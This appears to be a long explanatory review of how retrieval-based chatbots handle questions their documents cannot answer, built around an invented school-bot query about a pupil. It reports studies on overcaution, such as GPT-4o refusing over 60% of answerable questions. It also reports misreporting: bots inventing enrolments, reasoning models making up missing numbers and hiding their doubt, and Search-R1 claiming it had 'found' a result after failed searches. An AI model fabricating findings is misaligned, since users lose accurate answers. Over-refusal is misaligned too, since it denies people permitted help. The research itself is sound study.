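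A smaller test in the same paper is easier to interpret. The team took 115 hard questions and labelled by hand whether the passages for each one were sufficient. For 52 of the questions they were not, although the passages often contained closely related information and a name from the question. The first three columns of figures show what the models did with those 52 questions:

| Model | Refused | Wrong answer | Right answer | Refused although passages were sufficient |
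|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

Each question here accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Every model answered more than a quarter of the questions for which its passages lacked enough information, and for every model except GPT-4o, most of those answers were wrong.

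### Right answers from insufficient passages

On the larger question sets, the leading models gave the right answer to between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues think that this is mostly because the models knew the answers from training. They also found right answers to questions that a model had got wrong without passages, and sorted the cases into types:

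- Some questions leave few options. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and so is a guess at which of two bands has more members.
- Some passages supply part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages named the voice of Mickey Mouse but did not say that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series, which the model had to infer.
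- Some questions are ambiguous, and the model happens to pick the intended meaning.
- Sometimes the automatic grader was wrong about the passages or the answer. On the 115 hand-labelled questions, the best grader agreed with people about the passages 93% of the time.

In both the *Mickey's Safari* case and the Lakeview answer, the passages contain the last step (who voices Mickey, what Lakeview teaches) and the model adds the missing step before it (that the game features Mickey, that Asha attends Lakeview). The model can infer the first from the game's title, but nothing about Asha's name indicates her school. A habit that produces right answers about famous characters can therefore lead the model to invent a private individual's school.

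### When irrelevant passages increase refusals

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, seem to have found the opposite of Joren and colleagues. They gave small open models short factual questions with different mixtures of useful and irrelevant passages. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Passages in the prompt | Questions refused | Right when it answered |
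|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 41.1% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 16.8% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 0% | 86.3% |

The researchers were mainly concerned about over-refusal. They first tested which questions the model could answer from memory. When given ten irrelevant passages, the model refused 35.5% of those questions. The published rates imply that it also refused about 37% of the questions it could not answer from memory. So the irrelevant passages made the model refuse more often, but at about the same rate whether or not it knew the answer.

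Zhou and colleagues let the model use its parametric knowledge, so refusing a question it could answer from memory counts against it. Under the forum developer's policy of answering only from the documents, every refusal in the middle row was correct, and the model failed on the 63.7% of questions it answered without support from the passages.

The two studies are compatible because the models started from different refusal rates and received different passages. Without passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every question, so its refusal rate could only fall, while Qwen refused almost none, so its rate could hardly fall. Many of the passages in Joren and colleagues' study contained the answer, and when Zhou and colleagues added a single useful passage, Qwen's refusals also fell, to zero.

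Model size does not explain the difference well. Joren and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, which is about as small as Qwen. Adding passages cut its refusals from 29.8% to 11.8% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several documents, but raised them slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%, on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence shows when its answer is wrong. They asked each question 16 times and took as the confidence *c* the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

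Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |

The models' confidence was a good guide to whether their answers were correct when one passage was useful, but with only irrelevant passages, they became strongly overconfident in the answers they did give. If the school bot had only irrelevant passages and named Lakeview 16 times out of 16, that would be weak evidence that Asha goes there.

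### Answerable questions made unanswerable

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) created gaps on purpose, whereas the studies described so far used gaps already in the passages. They started with 100 questions, each with one Wikipedia passage that answers it, and kept only questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage following one of 176 instructions, each designed to introduce a particular defect.

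The defects fall into six kinds. The last column below adds invented versions for the school bot:

| Defect | Example from the paper | School version |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment | Two listed schools are called Northfield |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | Two pages give Northfield different curricula |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | No page says which school Asha attends |
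| False premise | The question mentions a "Mars division" that does not exist | The question mentions Northfield's boarding house, and Northfield has none |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the passage gives two people's salaries | The question asks about one pupil, and the pages describe whole schools |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the passage gives their dimensions | The question asks which school is the nicest |

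Asha's question fits two of the rows. A fact is missing, and the documents describe schools when the question is about a pupil.

Each defect comes in three strengths. At the lowest, the flaw is slight enough that a careful reader can still answer, so the model should too. At the other two, the model should refuse. Four models checked every rewritten case, and the team kept only the 1,600 that all four approved. An expert reviewed 180 of these, and 93.1% passed.

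The models had to answer or reply with a code for the reason they were refusing. "Refusal accuracy" is the share of unanswerable questions for which a model refused and also gave the right code. The best result was 73.0%, from Claude Sonnet 4. That does not mean it answered the other 27%, because a model that refuses a question for the wrong reason also loses the point. Plain missed-refusal rates were much lower:

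| Model | Missed refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 62.8% |
| Claude models | About 11% | 32% to 42% |
| o4-mini | 21.5% | 17.8% |

Models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to refuse more answerable ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.78. GPT-4o, which looks like the safest model in the table, refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

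The 60% refusal rate is for "answerable" questions that were slightly flawed versions of ones GPT-4o had answered correctly. A school bot built on GPT-4o would not necessarily refuse 60% of plain questions about Northfield, but it might refuse many whose wording or source text was slightly flawed.

Missing information and the wrong level of detail are the two defects that fit Asha's question. Models correctly identified missing information in 76% to 98% of cases. For the wrong level of detail, the best score was 31.1%, and most models scored close to zero.

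Both results are probably exaggerated, because models used "missing information" as a default reason, giving it in a quarter of all their replies. A model that gave this reason every time would score 100% on missing information and 0% on level of detail without detecting either problem. In many level-of-detail cases, the model did refuse but gave missing information as the reason, which would be a perfectly good reply for a relative asking about Asha.

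The instructions may also partly explain the low missed-refusal rates. A prompt with a list of refusal codes presents refusing as a normal reply and describes what to look for. The forum developer's prompt had only one sentence about refusing.

### Questions with many passages

Muhamed and colleagues repeated the test with ten passages per question, up to five of them relevant and the rest noise. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest refusal accuracy, at 47.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 73.0% to 36.1%. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the questions it should have refused.

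The expert passed only 88.3% of the cases reviewed, so a few of these cases were faulty, but too few to explain drops of this size. With more passages, a model has more text to search before it can conclude that something is missing, and more plausible substitutes to choose from. The study did not separate these two effects.

The questions and passages for this version came from *GaRAGe*, a benchmark by Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). It has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages, and people marked which passages were relevant. The passages come from private document collections and the web, a mix that makes the benchmark closer to a company's knowledge base than tests that use Wikipedia alone.

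When none of the passages was relevant, even the best model declined to answer only 31% of the time and answered the other 69%. When relevant passages were available, at most 60% of answers addressed the request and relied only on those passages. The researchers describe a tendency to "over-summarise", in which models blend whatever the search returned into their answers. A model with this tendency would use three school curricula to answer a question about Asha.

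### Do larger or reasoning models refuse better?

*AbstentionBench*, from Meta, covers many more kinds of question. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tests 20 models released up to early 2025. Some datasets, such as SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, supply passages; QASPER's questions are about scientific papers. Others have no passages and contain questions about things nobody knows.

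Results ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero, depending on the dataset. Models did very well on questions with no known answer, but they almost never declined to answer on MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out key facts about the patient. Asha's case is more like MediQ, because an answer exists but the text lacks the fact needed to reach it. *AbstentionBench* calls this "underspecified context", and it was among the harder categories even for the model with the best average.

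The average refusal rate was about the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But Muhamed and colleagues found that refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, while it stayed below 17% for Qwen 1.5 models of every size. Size may have mattered more for Llama in their test because their measure also requires the right reason for refusing.

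Training for step-by-step reasoning made refusals less frequent. The Meta team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and the reasoning models refused unanswerable questions 24% less often on average. They refused less often even in mathematics and science, where they answered more of the answerable questions correctly.

The team made some of these questions by deleting the background from a maths problem and keeping only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and then solved the problem, much as the forum bot made up an enrolment. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers.

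Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help either. With a longer limit, both reasoning models generally became more accurate, but their refusal rates did not rise and sometimes fell. Changing the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, Muhamed and colleagues found that up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved refusal accuracy by less than one point.

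*AbstentionBench* used a small Llama model to label which replies counted as refusals, and those labels matched human labels 88% of the time. So differences of a few points between models are not very informative, but the gap between MediQ and the questions with no known answer is far too large to come from grading errors.

### Three commercial products

All the tests above gave passages directly to a model. In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested complete products, each with its own search. They took 1,000 short factual questions and collected one web page for each. For 18 of the questions, the page did not contain the answer. The team had not planned this but kept those questions to see what the products would do.

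These 18 are true in-topic unanswerable questions, since the knowledge base has a page collected for each one that lacks the fact. Each product received every question three times, which makes 54 trials:

| Product | Model | Absent answers attempted | Of these, factually correct | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | About 2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | Under 1% |
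| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | About 10% |

The last column is derived from the paper's counts. CustomGPT.ai's product had a slightly lower rate of unsupported answers than OpenAI's, but about five times as many over-refusals. Google's product hardly ever refused to answer and had the highest accuracy of the three on the full set of questions, at 96.8%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it.

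The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They released their logs, and their product did not come first on their main score, but they chose the questions and the scoring rule.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 54 trials, because the products behaved almost identically each time they received the same question. If each question is counted once, OpenAI's product answered 4 of 18 and CustomGPT.ai's answered 3. A 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 18 runs from about 9% to 45%. The test therefore can't rank those two products, but it does distinguish both from Google's.

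The instructions also differed. The OpenAI and Google products received the same message, which told them to rely on the knowledge base and gave them wording to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such a message, yet its product declined the most. Google's product failed to follow the instruction in nearly every trial, which is further evidence that an instruction to refuse is not enough by itself.

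Many of the unsupported answers were true, because the questions were about public facts that the models could have learned in training. That would not happen with Asha. The researchers expect that a product that never declines to answer will invent answers about private documents, but they did not test this.

The search step may explain part of the difference between products. In 89% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals of answerable questions, the product's search had returned no citations. The researchers conclude that it declines when the search finds nothing, though a refusal might also lack citations because it makes no claims. Google's search attached passages to nearly every request. If an empty search triggers the refusal, that wouldn't stop the school bot from making up an answer about Asha, because its search returns three curricula when someone asks about her.

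A citation did not show that an answer was correct either. Outside the 18 questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited a source, and Google's search had supplied passages for every wrong answer its product gave.

### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* tested products that lawyers pay for. In a February 2024 interview, an executive at Thomson Reuters said that RAG reduced hallucinations in one of the company's tools "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues asked that tool and two others more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results, and they checked the replies by hand.

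Each tool hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as support for a statement.

| Tool | Main result |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Accurate on 65% of questions, the highest |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Accurate on 42%, with nearly twice as many hallucinations as the other two tools |
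| Ask Practical Law AI | Incomplete on more than 60%, meaning that it refused or gave no proper source |

Hallucination rates need to account for refusals, as Ask Practical Law AI shows. It hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions, which was among the lowest overall rates, but it gave a complete reply to fewer than 40%. So more than two in five of its complete replies contained a hallucination.

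Westlaw's tool once cited a paragraph that does not exist in the federal bankruptcy rules. It reported that this paragraph makes certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot waive them.

The study shows that RAG products sold to professionals still made up a good deal in 2024, but these percentages don't measure how often they did so when the databases lacked the answer. The databases could answer many of the questions, and the tools could fail on those by misreading a case or citing one that a later court had overruled.

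### Comparing the rates

The results that come closest to a missed-refusal rate are these:

| Study | What the model had in place of an answer | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, hand-labelled questions | Related but insufficient passages | 27% to 50% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, one passage | A passage or question with a deliberate defect | 4% (GPT-4o), 22% (o4-mini) |
| Muhamed and colleagues, ten passages | The same kinds of defect, with noise | 54% (Nova Premier) |
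| Zhou and colleagues | Ten irrelevant passages | 64% (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| *GaRAGe* | No relevant passage | At least 69% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | A collected page that lacks the fact | 17% to 98% |

The lowest rates come from the test that gave models one passage and a list of reasons to refuse. Rates were mostly higher when models got several passages or plainer instructions, as most chatbots do. This is only a rough pattern, because no single test varied all of these things together. None of the studies used questions about a person the documents never mention, so the rates don't apply directly to Asha's question.

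The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis tested newer models on factual recall without documents. The hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct) was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

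Google's models were the most cautious in that test, but its product was the least cautious in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues. These results don't conflict, because the models are a generation apart and only the product had passages to draw on. They suggest that how a company's models behave without documents, or how its product behaved last year, is not a reliable guide to how its document chatbot behaves now.

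Even a reliable missed-refusal rate does not tell an operator how many of a bot's answers to distrust. That also depends on how many questions have no answer in the documents. Let *u* be the share of such questions, *m* the missed-refusal rate and *r* the over-refusal rate. Then the share of the bot's answers that respond to a question the documents can't settle is

*um* / (*um* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*))

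With the rates from the product test, this gives:

| Questions whose answer is missing (*u*) | OpenAI | Google | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8%, as in the test | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 18% | 50% | 16% |

Missing answers were so rare in the test that even a product that nearly always guessed lost little by it. They could be much more common for a school bot. If its documents describe only schools and half of its users are relatives asking about particular children, nearly one answer in five would be unsupported even at the OpenAI product's rate. The school could estimate *u* by sampling real questions from its chat logs and checking by hand whether the documents answer them.

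## What can be checked before the bot answers?

Before the bot replies, software can check at several points whether the documents contain the answer. It can check the name in the question as soon as the question arrives, examine the search scores, and have a second model judge the passages. The instruction to refuse when the answer is missing takes effect last, because the answering model reads it together with the question and the passages.

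### Looking up the name

For Asha's question, the simplest check is to look for her name before searching for anything else. Suppose the schools keep a table with one row for each pupil. Software can extract "Asha Rao" from the question and count the matching rows:

| Rows for "Asha Rao" | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| None | Reply that it has no record of her, without calling the language model |
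| One | Read her school from the row, then find that school's curriculum |
| Two or more | Ask which Asha Rao the relative means |

The table gives the bot the enrolment it would otherwise invent. But a public bot with such a table could tell a stranger where a child goes to school, so the operator would also have to check who is asking.

If the information is in text, a developer can attach fields such as "company" or "pupil" to each passage and search only the passages whose fields match the question. A filter on the company name would have excluded the passages from Entegris and NVIDIA that Amin's search returned for a question about Moderna, and a filter for a pupil called Asha Rao would return nothing.

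Wu and colleagues built MES-RAG, which stores each entity's information separately to prevent confusion between similar entities. GPT-4o selects the question's entity from a predefined list, and the system searches only that entity's data. If the question is about an entity that the knowledge base lacks, the system's reply identifies the missing entity.

The team tested this on data about 274 vehicle brands. Searching one entity's data instead of the whole collection raised the share of questions for which the top result was relevant from 39% to 97%. The accuracy of a basic RAG system rose from 58% to 83%, and each of four more elaborate systems gained 12 to 14 points. The system made only five errors on 200 questions unrelated to its data, such as one about Apple's history in the car industry. Those questions are easier to reject than Asha's, which is about a subject the school bot does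 cover.

The step that selects the entity could still carry over the wrong entity from an earlier question, as question rewriting can. The prompt includes an instruction to refer back to entities mentioned earlier if necessary. If the list contains only schools, GPT-4o might select Northfield for "And Asha Rao?" after a question about Northfield. A safer version would extract every name in the question, including names not on the list.

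### Searches that can return nothing

A similarity search always has a closest passage, but a search for exact words can come back empty. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, had a language model write its searches as logical expressions. For Asha, the model could search for

"Asha Rao" AND (curriculum OR syllabus)

The quotation marks limit the search to passages with the exact name, and no passage in the school bot's knowledge base would match. When passages match, the system ranks them by a standard keyword score.

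The team compared this with a hybrid search that combined keywords and embeddings. The same model could search up to eight times with either method. They removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three question sets, so the right reply was a refusal:

| Question set | Refused: hybrid → logical | Wrong, unsupported answers: hybrid → logical |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.3% → 94.3% | 5.0% → 2.8% |
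| HotpotQA | 66.0% → 73.3% | 16.0% → 11.0% |
| MuSiQue | 72.8% → 80.8% | 17.5% → 11.0% |
| Average | 76.7% → 82.8% | 12.8% → 8.3% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave the correct answer even though the evidence was gone. Zeng and colleagues think repeated failures of an explicit search signal missing evidence more clearly than a list of loosely related passages does. That is plausible, but the two methods also returned different passages, and the study did not separate the effects of these two differences.

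The gain could disappear if the model broadens its search too much. The tool's description includes advice to relax the constraints when a search finds nothing. If the model dropped Asha's name and searched for "curriculum" alone, it would get the same three school passages as before. A developer could let the model change the other words but require it to keep the name.

Logical search can also be less accurate than hybrid search on questions that do have answers. Across the three question sets, both methods scored about 72% when searching a large Wikipedia collection, but on collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages, logical search scored 78.4% and hybrid search 80.7%. Logical search also did worse with a small model, which suggests that writing good logical searches takes some skill.

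### Nicknames, misspellings and shared names

Exact matching fails when the question and the record use different forms of a name. When Joren and colleagues were grading answers, a program that compared strings marked "Jerry Buss" wrong because the reference answer was "Gerald Hatten Buss". Similarly, a school bot might report no record of "Ash Rao" when the table lists her as Asha. Zeng and colleagues' method lets the model add alternative names with OR, but this works only if the model generates the right ones.

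Looser matching has the opposite risk. If the software accepts names that differ by one letter, it will tolerate a typing error, but it will also match Asha Rao to a pupil called Isha Rao. The bot would then give Asha another child's school and curriculum. This could be harder to spot than the Lakeview reply, because the enrolment record is real. When the software finds only a near match, the bot should ask the user to confirm the spelling before it answers.

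Even a single exact match may be the wrong person. The relative may be asking about an Asha Rao at a school the bot doesn't cover, while another girl with the same name attends Northfield. Checking a second detail, such as a date of birth, would reduce that risk.

### Similarity cut-offs

Many developers set a minimum similarity score below which the bot refuses. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, measured how well this works on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer. Their knowledge base held 950 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0. They asked 100 questions of each of three kinds, and their cut-offs averaged 0.50:

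| Kind of question | Average score of the top passage | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 9% |
| In-topic but unanswerable | 0.56 | 28% |
| About an article that is not in the knowledge base | 0.44 | 88% |

The cut-off catches most off-topic questions because no passage is about anything similar, but the top score for an in-topic question is almost as high as for an answerable one. Asha's question, with its invented top score of 0.58, would pass a cut-off of 0.50. (Scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable.)

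The researchers set the cut-off by split conformal calibration, a method that limits a chosen kind of error. They took *n* answerable questions, recorded the top score for each, and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. For a target error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position

*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 50 questions and α = 0.1, *k* is 5, so the cut-off is the fifth-lowest score. Now add one new answerable question. If it comes from the same mix as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the order. The chance that it falls below the cut-off is therefore 5/51, or 9.8%.

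This assumption, called exchangeability, fails if the questions change. A school that calibrated its bot in spring might get quite different questions in September. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis repeated the procedure with 2,000 random splits of their questions, and the cut-off let through at least 90% of the answerable questions in only 61% of the splits.

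The 10% limit caps how many answerable questions the bot refuses, but not how many unanswerable ones get through. A developer could use unanswerable questions to set the cut-off instead, but the two groups' scores overlap too much. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, a cut-off that let through only 10% of the in-topic unanswerable questions would reject about 80% of the answerable ones.

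The models in this study could also refuse without the cut-off. Adding it raised the share of in-topic unanswerable questions they declined by 3 to 7 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct answers by 2 to 8 points.

Other conformal methods limit different errors:

- *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) uses a chosen error rate to decide which passages to trust. A passage counts as correct in calibration if it scores high enough and comes from the right document. Asha's question has no right document.
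- *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that limits the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. A bot that answered one question in ten and got half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit, although its answers would be no better than a coin toss.
- *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) removes poorly supported claims from a drafted answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a 90% target left some text in 61% of responses. A 95% target left some in only 21%.

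The pattern of scores may be more informative than the top score. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) cites research in which measures such as the gap between scores raised AUROC for refusal decisions by up to 0.16 over raw similarity. In the invented school example, the top two scores are 0.58 and 0.57 for Asha's question, but 0.81 and 0.63 for the question about Northfield's curriculum, because one passage clearly fits best. A small gap can also mean that several passages are useful, as they would be for "Which curricula do your schools teach?"

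Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, built a detector from 14 such measures, based on keyword scores. They took a Wikipedia index, deleted the passages needed to answer 557 questions, and let models search what remained. They set the detector to wrongly flag at most 5% of the answerable questions used to calibrate it. When Qwen3-8B wrote the searches, the detector caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one of the two question sets and 37% in the other.

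### Asking a second model to judge the passages

A sufficiency check gives the question and the retrieved passages to another model, which judges whether an answer can follow from them. In Joren and colleagues' version, the judging model first lists the smaller questions that it would need to answer, including any assumptions in the original. It answers each one from the passages and only then gives a verdict. For Asha, the list might be:

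1. Does any passage mention Asha Rao?
2. Which school does she attend?
3. Which curriculum does that school follow?

The passages answer neither of the first two, so the judge should return "insufficient". This test is better than a similarity score because it checks directly for the missing link. The prompt for the best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also included one worked example, which raised its accuracy on the 115 hand-labelled cases from 87% to 93%. Its precision and recall imply that in about half of its eight remaining mistakes, it accepted insufficient passages.

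How the software presents the passages can also affect the result. A cheaper judge in the same study could read only 1,600 tokens at a time, so the team split longer texts into parts and accepted a text if any one part was sufficient. If Asha's enrolment were in one part and Northfield's curriculum in another, that judge should reject both parts, even though together they answer the question.

Chandradevan and colleagues tested a strict judge that filtered out passages. If none remained, the search tool reported a failure. With Qwen3-8B, it reported failures on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also on about three in ten of the answerable ones. Of their realistic detectors, the strict judge was the best at catching missing answers but also caused the most false refusals.

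### When should an insufficient verdict block the answer?

Refusing whenever the judge returns "insufficient" would lose the correct answers that models often give without sufficient passages. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 83.4% when the passages were sufficient. Out of 100 questions, refusing would therefore lose about 27 correct answers and keep the roughly 37 given with sufficient passages.

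To keep some of these answers, Joren and colleagues combined the verdict with the model's confidence in its answer. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model repeatedly judge whether they were right. A simple formula, fitted to data, then estimated the chance of an error:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b*·*c* + *d*·*s*))

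Here *c* is the confidence, *s* is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if not, and *a*, *b* and *d* are fitted parameters. The system refuses to answer when the estimated chance of an error is above a limit. A developer can set this limit to control what share of questions the system answers.

The combination improved accuracy among answered questions by more than 10 points over confidence alone for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was more than 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, the fitted value of *d* for Gemma was zero, so the verdict added nothing.

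This method suits a bot that may use what the model learned in training. The forum developer's bot was supposed to answer only from its documents, so the 27 "lost" answers would all have been unsupported. The formula could also let a wrong answer through, because high confidence in Lakeview can outweigh an insufficient verdict. A documents-only bot should refuse whenever the verdict is insufficient, even though it will refuse more often.

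The team also tried to teach a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to refuse by itself. They trained it on 2,000 examples. In two of the three versions they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the passages were insufficient. These are the results on MuSiQue:

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
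| "I don't know" at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for insufficient passages | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

All three versions refused less often than the untrained model, and the results on HotpotQA followed the same pattern. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept whichever saved version gave the most correct answers. Selecting for correct answers may have favoured versions that guessed, much as benchmarks that score only accuracy do.

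### What an instruction can add

The forum developer's instruction to answer only from the content requires the model to check whether the content is sufficient while it is also writing the reply. The model has to detect that a link is missing, avoid using its training data to fill the gap, and begin with a refusal. The Lakeview reply could also count as following the instruction as worded, because it does take its school and its curriculum from the content.

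*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* compared three prompts on small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages that either supported the answer or were related but lacked it. The figures in the middle column are averages of the paper's results for three models and two question sets:

| Prompt | Answered when the answer was missing | Answered when all passages supported an answer |
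|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 6.2% | 91.7% |
| Also refuse if the context is insufficient | 0.3% | 79.3% |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 78.5% |

An explicit rule nearly eliminated answers to questions with missing evidence, but it also lowered coverage by about 12 points when the evidence was present. Nearly half of the answers it suppressed had been correct. The rule also offers little protection against false documents. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, the models with the rule still answered 41.6% of the questions.

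These prompts worked much better than the forum developer's, perhaps because of the output format. Software forced every reply to begin with a field that read either "answer" or "abstain", so the model had to decide before writing an answer. The reasoning came after the decision, which may be why the third prompt added so little.

The questions may also have been easier than Asha's. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis told their models to answer only from the passages and to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if they couldn't. The models declined at least 91% of off-topic questions but only 47% to 71% of the unanswerable on-topic ones, depending on model size. The on-topic questions came from SQuAD 2.0 and, like Asha's, had plausible wrong answers in their passages.

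Small changes of wording can also affect how often a model refuses to answer. In a test reported in *PrismRAG* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B already had an instruction to say "I don't know", and emphasising it again in the reasoning steps raised refusals from 11.7% to 21.4%. Wrong answers fell by 2.9 points, but correct answers fell by 6.7. A prompt that described when not to answer did better in *AbstentionBench*, increasing refusals without significantly reducing answers to other questions.

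Chandradevan and colleagues compared an instruction with a change to what the search returned. The instruction was to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results contained no supporting evidence. In the other conditions, the search tool either added a warning to the passages or replaced them with a message. These are the average refusal rates on unanswerable questions for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5:

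| What the model received | Refused |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% |
| Ordinary passages and the instruction | 32.3% |
| Ordinary passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that nothing reliable was found | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

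Removing the passages helped far more than warning the model about them. When given ordinary passages, these and other models in the study copied words from an irrelevant passage in 65% of their wrong answers. Software that found no record of Asha could therefore withhold the three school passages instead of adding another warning.

In this comparison, the researchers could tell the tool which questions were unanswerable because they had deleted the evidence. A real system would need one of the weaker detectors or a name lookup.

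Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, behaved differently. They refused 1.4% of unanswerable questions with ordinary passages, 17.3% with the instruction, and only 3.2% when the tool explained that it had found nothing. They often answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions even after the tool reported a failure. A capable recent model may therefore still answer when the search finds nothing.

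Search-R1 is a model trained to search and rewarded for correct answers. After four failed searches in a row, it invented a result, writing that it had "found out" that Laertes's father is Polonius. An operator can avoid this by having the software send a fixed reply instead of calling the model when a lookup fails.

### What should the bot reply instead?

Once a check has found that Asha's school is missing, the bot has at least three reasonable replies:

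| Reply | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't find Asha Rao in these documents." | It makes no claim about her | The relative may not know that naming a school would help |
| "Which school does she attend?" | The answer supplies the missing link | It suggests that she attends one of the listed schools |
| "No document mentions Asha. If she attends Northfield, she follows the International Baccalaureate." | It gives the relative something useful at once | The relative may overlook the "if" |

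A clarifying question is useful only if the reply could complete the answer. If the relative says "Northfield", the bot can combine that with the Northfield passage. If the relative had asked for Asha's exam results, knowing her school would not help, and a refusal would be better. The conditional answer should cover all three schools, since mentioning only Northfield would suggest that she goes there. With 300 schools, covering them all would be impractical, so the bot should ask which one she attends.

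*MARO* (2026) tested question-answering systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of which the reports could not answer. One system with a strict instruction to refuse turned down all ten, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. In about half of those mistaken refusals, the search had found supporting evidence. Another system mostly acknowledged that the answer was missing and then gave related information, and in the first run it never plainly refused any of the ten. It scored higher than the strict system on the answerable questions, but the difference across all 100 was too small to be sure of.

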